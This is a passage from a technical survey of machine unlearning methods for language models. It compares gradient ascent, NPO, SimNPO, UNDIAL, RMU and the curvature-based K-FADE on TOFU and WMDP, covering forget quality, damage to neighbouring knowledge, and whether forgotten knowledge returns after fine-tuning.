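| SimNPO | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| UNDIAL | 0.016 | 0.57 | – | – |

NPO and SimNPO were the only methods in the table to pass the 0.05 threshold. The KL term made almost no difference on Llama-2-7B. Its gradient is zero at the start, when the model matches the original, so it can only counteract damage that ascent has already done. In *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), however, the KL term raised utility on the 5% set from 0.02 to 0.40, but forget quality fell from 0.05 to 0.006.

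When Block and colleagues moved to the 10% forget set, gradient difference passed the threshold with a forget quality of 0.065, but it did so by ruining the model, whose utility was zero. Gradient ascent left utility almost unchanged and forget quality at zero, so the chosen settings had barely changed the model. SimNPO did best of the methods in the table, with 0.54, while NPO fell to 0.19.

Block and colleagues chose each method's settings mainly by forget quality, which requires a retrained model. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 trials and chose settings using only measures of memorisation and utility, as a developer without a retrained model would have to. Their TOFU results look quite different:

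| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Here only the privacy score, which comes from four membership inference attacks, depends on the retrained model. NPO forgot more than retraining would and had a privacy score of just 0.06. Choosing settings by how much the model forgets probably encourages this excess forgetting.

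The combined score, a harmonic mean, has the same bias. A model that scored 0.60 on forgetting, 0.90 on privacy and 0.99 on utility would have a combined score of 0.79, well above the retrained model's 0.58. Comparing each column with the retrained model's row is more informative, and SimNPO came closest to that row.

SimNPO's lead does not hold on every model. *Cascade* (2026) reports the average probability that models assign to the answers they were meant to forget. On Llama-3.2-1B with a 10% forget set, this was 0.22 after retraining, 0.34 after NPO, 0.40 after UNDIAL and 0.56 after SimNPO. On Qwen3-4B with a 5% forget set, it was 0.08 after retraining and 0.95 after SimNPO, so the SimNPO model had forgotten almost nothing.

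Tuning accounts for much of the disagreement between papers. RMU, which distorts a model's internal activations, had a forget quality of 0.001 and zero utility when Block and colleagues used it to remove 10% of the authors from Llama 3.1 8B. With the instruction-tuned version of that model and the same forget set, *Learning What to Forget* (2026) ranks RMU second among all the methods tested, after a tuning search that included the choice of layer to distort. SimNPO's published forget quality on TOFU ranges from 0.017 in Huang and colleagues' extrapolation experiments to the 0.99 its inventors reported.

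Results also vary between runs. In *H2DF* (2026), the forget loss after gradient ascent had a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.20 across three seeds, while gradient difference varied much less. Three seeds are too few to estimate this variation precisely, but enough to make a single gradient ascent run hard to trust.

### Curvature with billions of weights

K-FADE, the method proposed in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, brings the Newton step to language models. Its derivation starts from the damage that a small change in the weights, δ, does to the retained outputs:

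KL(original‖changed) ≈ ½δᵀGδ.

G is the Gauss-Newton, or Fisher, matrix on the retain set. K-FADE looks for the change that raises the forget loss most for a fixed amount of this damage. If g is the gradient of the forget loss, the answer is

δ = α · G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g).

The method works as follows:

1. Estimate G on a sample of the retain set with K-FAC, which stores two small matrices per layer.
2. Compute g on the forget set.
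3. Multiply g by the damped inverse of G.
4. Rescale the result as in the formula and add it to the weights.

Gradient difference estimates the effect on retained text from a new small batch at every step. K-FADE gathers that information from the whole retain sample before updating the model, so one step was enough on TOFU. It reached a forget quality of 0.87 on the 5% set and 0.85 on the 10% set, with a utility of 0.57 on both. The researchers chose the runs with the highest product of forget quality and utility, so their selection also relied on the retrained model.

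The rescaling makes the size of the step predictable, but it discards the Newton step's estimate of how far to move. In the ten-point example, g is −9 and G is 1, so the step moves θ by −α. Setting α to 1 gives the retrained model, while setting it to 2 overshoots and leaves θ as far from the retrained model as it was at the start. K-FADE therefore moves in a better direction than gradient ascent, but someone still has to choose α.

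Memory limits the choice of curvature estimate. A feed-forward weight matrix in Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 59 million. Its full curvature matrix would have 3.4 quadrillion entries. K-FAC needs 4,096² + 14,336² numbers, about 222 million, or nearly four times the number of weights. A diagonal estimate needs only 59 million. K-FADE keeps the total manageable by changing only the feed-forward layers, and on Zephyr it changes those in only four of the model's transformer blocks.

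The extra memory improves the result. On Phi-1.5, the researchers compared K-FAC with a diagonal estimate and with no curvature. The diagonal version could also reach a high forget quality, but only with much more damage to retained outputs and utility. EK-FAC, the corrected version, did about as well as K-FAC. On TOFU, fitting EK-FAC on the full retain set took about as long as retraining, so the time savings came from using plain K-FAC or fewer examples. With 900 examples, EK-FAC took about as long as SimNPO. A developer can also reuse the fitted matrices for later requests and try other step sizes with little extra computation.

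Second-order optimisers apply curvature at every training step instead. SOUL, for instance, uses the Sophia optimiser, which divides each weight's update by a running diagonal estimate of the curvature. When the Gauss-Newton researchers ran SOUL with its default settings on the 10% TOFU set, it kept a utility of 0.58 but had a forget quality of about 10⁻¹³. When asked for a forgotten author's name, the model output stray Cyrillic characters. SOUL's inventors had reported better forgetting, but their measure didn't require outputs to match a retrained model's.

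Other methods use sensitivity estimates to choose which weights to change. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe one that freezes the weights most important for general ability, applies gradient ascent to those most relevant to the forget set, and trains the rest on retained data. LoKU uses Fisher information to choose the starting values of a LoRA adapter. This should direct training towards the weights that matter for the forget set, but doesn't guarantee that the changes stay there. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested LoKU on WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B and found that it damaged the model's handling of ordinary text almost as much as its hazardous knowledge.

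### Self-distillation with altered logits

Distillation needs a teacher, and a language model can supply its own if the developer edits its outputs first. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, do this one token at a time:

1. Run the original model on a forget text and record its logits at each position.
2. Subtract a constant γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next.
3. Convert the altered logits to probabilities with softmax. These are the fixed targets.
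4. Train a copy of the model to match them, using ordinary descent on the cross-entropy.

The subtraction divides the token's odds by e^γ. Suppose the original model gives the next token a probability of 0.90 and its closest rival 0.06. With γ = 3, their target probabilities are about 0.31 and 0.41. The rival becomes the most likely choice, and the other tokens keep their relative order.

The gradient with respect to the token's logit is the student's probability minus the target, which starts at 0.90 − 0.31 = 0.59. It shrinks to zero as the student approaches the target. If the student overshoots, the gradient changes sign and moves the probability back toward the target. Gradient ascent has no target probability at which its updates stop and reverse.

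Dong and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a small model with 125 million weights, using passages it had memorised. The table shows each method at increasing strengths. Overlap is the share of three-token sequences in the model's continuations that also appear in the forgotten text. A higher MAUVE score means the generated text more closely resembles human writing.

| Model | Overlap | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
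| Original | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| Gradient ascent, medium | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| Gradient ascent, strong | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| NPO, weak | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| NPO, strong | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 |

At mild settings, NPO did slightly better than UNDIAL. When Dong and colleagues used stronger settings, NPO collapsed while UNDIAL levelled off. Raising UNDIAL's γ from 10 to 30 changed little, because the target probability for a typical token is already close to zero at 10. UNDIAL's text was still noticeably worse than the original model's at both values.

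Like the bad teacher method, UNDIAL trains towards a steady target that can still be wrong. It lowers a token's odds by the same factor however strongly the model memorised it. With γ = 3, a probability of 0.90 drops to 0.31, but one of 0.999 drops only to 0.98, so the most strongly memorised text changes least. The target also isn't based on an estimate of what a retrained model would predict. This is consistent with the results from Block and colleagues, where UNDIAL kept a reasonable utility but had a forget quality of 0.016 on the 5% set and zero on the 10% set.

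Several later methods change the target. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes Unilogit, which sets the token's target probability to that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, however confident the model was. The paper's own method stops suppressing the token once it no longer leads a few plausible alternatives by more than a chosen margin. *SHRED* (2026) needs no retain set. It uses the observation that the tokens hardest for a model to predict tend to be names, dates and technical terms, while the easiest are mostly punctuation and common phrases. *DUET* changes the teacher's prompt rather than its logits, then trains the student to match only the teacher's highest-scoring tokens.

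### Damage to related knowledge

Lowering the probability of one answer often weakens similar answers. In one experiment, training a language model to forget that Paris is the capital of France also made it forget, about 75% as strongly, that Rome is the capital of Italy. A model can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" in many ways, including by losing the meaning of "capital" in that context. The effect was very weak in languages with other alphabets, which suggests the model had lost something about the English phrase more than about the geography.

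General benchmarks can miss this kind of damage because few of their questions relate closely to the forgotten subject. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore tested Llama-3.1-8B on virology, college biology and computer security, neighbouring subjects that unlearning should not have affected. The table gives the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

| Method | Hazardous questions | Neighbouring subjects |
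|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 55% | 57% |
| Gradient difference | 55% | 59% |
| LoKU (Fisher-based adapter) | 59% | 59% |
| NPO | 29% | 16% |
| SimNPO | 32% | 23% |
| RMU | 48% | 28% |

Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU reduced the model's accuracy to chance on both the hazardous subjects and the neighbouring ones. NPO, SimNPO and RMU were more selective, but with each, the drop in accuracy on the neighbouring subjects was still more than half the drop on the hazardous ones.

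Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much each weight's Fisher value changed. For NPO, the values changed about twice as much on neighbouring texts as on the forget texts, although its accuracy fell less on the neighbouring texts. Across all 12 methods, selectivity measured inside the model was unrelated to selectivity in accuracy (correlation −0.13). A large internal shift may reflect damage that the questions did not detect, or it may have no practical effect.

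K-FADE's curvature estimate seems to help it unlearn selectively. On 30,000 ordinary instructions, the average KL divergence from the original Zephyr was 0.029 per token for K-FADE and 0.053 for RMU, at a similar accuracy on hazardous questions. Both methods still made the model answer some harmless questions about viruses or hacking with gibberish.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Further training often restores what a language model seemed to have forgotten. The Gauss-Newton researchers fine-tuned three unlearned versions of Zephyr for just 200 steps, one made with K-FADE, one with RMU and one with ELM, which steers the model towards harmless replies. Training on biology papers restored nearly all the lost accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Training on Wikipedia text fully restored the RMU and ELM models, while the K-FADE model recovered less.

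In a similar test by Ataee and Triantafillou, RMU's model regained 27 percentage points on the hazardous questions. Models from NPO, SimNPO and two related methods regained between 6 and 30 points. The models from gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU regained about one point at most, because they had lost so much general ability that a short training run couldn't repair them. Their small gains aren't a sign of better unlearning, so relearning results, like U-LiRA results, need to appear alongside utility.

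A developer who controls the weights can partly work around the problem by saving the change that unlearning made to them and adding it again after fine-tuning. In the Gauss-Newton experiments, this restored some of the forgetting for all three methods, and most for K-FADE. Reapplying the change doesn't help once other people have downloaded the model. Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh student gives more lasting protection but takes much more compute.

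### Removal or suppression

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that none of the families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting, which it defines as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. On this view, gradient ascent adds new training that changes the model's answers but leaves most of the underlying representations in place, rather than reversing the original training. Influence-based methods go further because they model how individual examples shaped the weights, but they assume the model behaves almost linearly.

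The Wikipedia result is strong evidence for suppression, because general encyclopedia text is unlikely to teach a model much about hazardous biology in 200 steps. Relearning from biology papers is weaker evidence, because a model that had never seen the hazardous documents would also improve with that training. WMDP has no such model, so the size of that improvement is unknown.

TOFU has a retrained model for comparison. Dorna and colleagues briefly trained unlearned and retrained models on its forget set, then divided the retrained model's gain in knowledge by the unlearned model's, capping the score at 1. A score of 0.5 means that the unlearned model gained twice as much. The score was 0.43 when they measured knowledge by the truth ratio and 0.68 when they measured how much of an answer the model needed to see before it could complete the rest, which suggests that traces of the answers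 remained. But it was 0.98 when they measured the probability of a reworded answer, so by that measure the unlearned models relearned at about the same rate as the retrained ones.

The case for removal is strongest for facts that a model learned in a short fine-tuning run. Ataee and Triantafillou found that most methods hardly changed the Fisher values on TOFU. They note that this could be correct, since removing a few fine-tuned facts may require only a small change. It could equally mean that nothing was removed, and the Fisher values alone aren't enough to tell which. K-FADE's high forget quality on TOFU is also consistent with removal, although forget quality only measures outputs.

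Ren and colleagues question whether removal is always necessary. They classify gradient ascent, NPO and second-order methods as attempts to remove knowledge and RMU as an attempt to suppress it, but note growing evidence that the first group often works by suppression too. A legal duty to delete personal data may require removal, while a filter for harmful answers may only need to control what the model produces. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* similarly argues that suppression can be enough to stop ordinary users from extracting copyrighted text through a chat interface, but that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting because an attacker with the weights can retrain the model.
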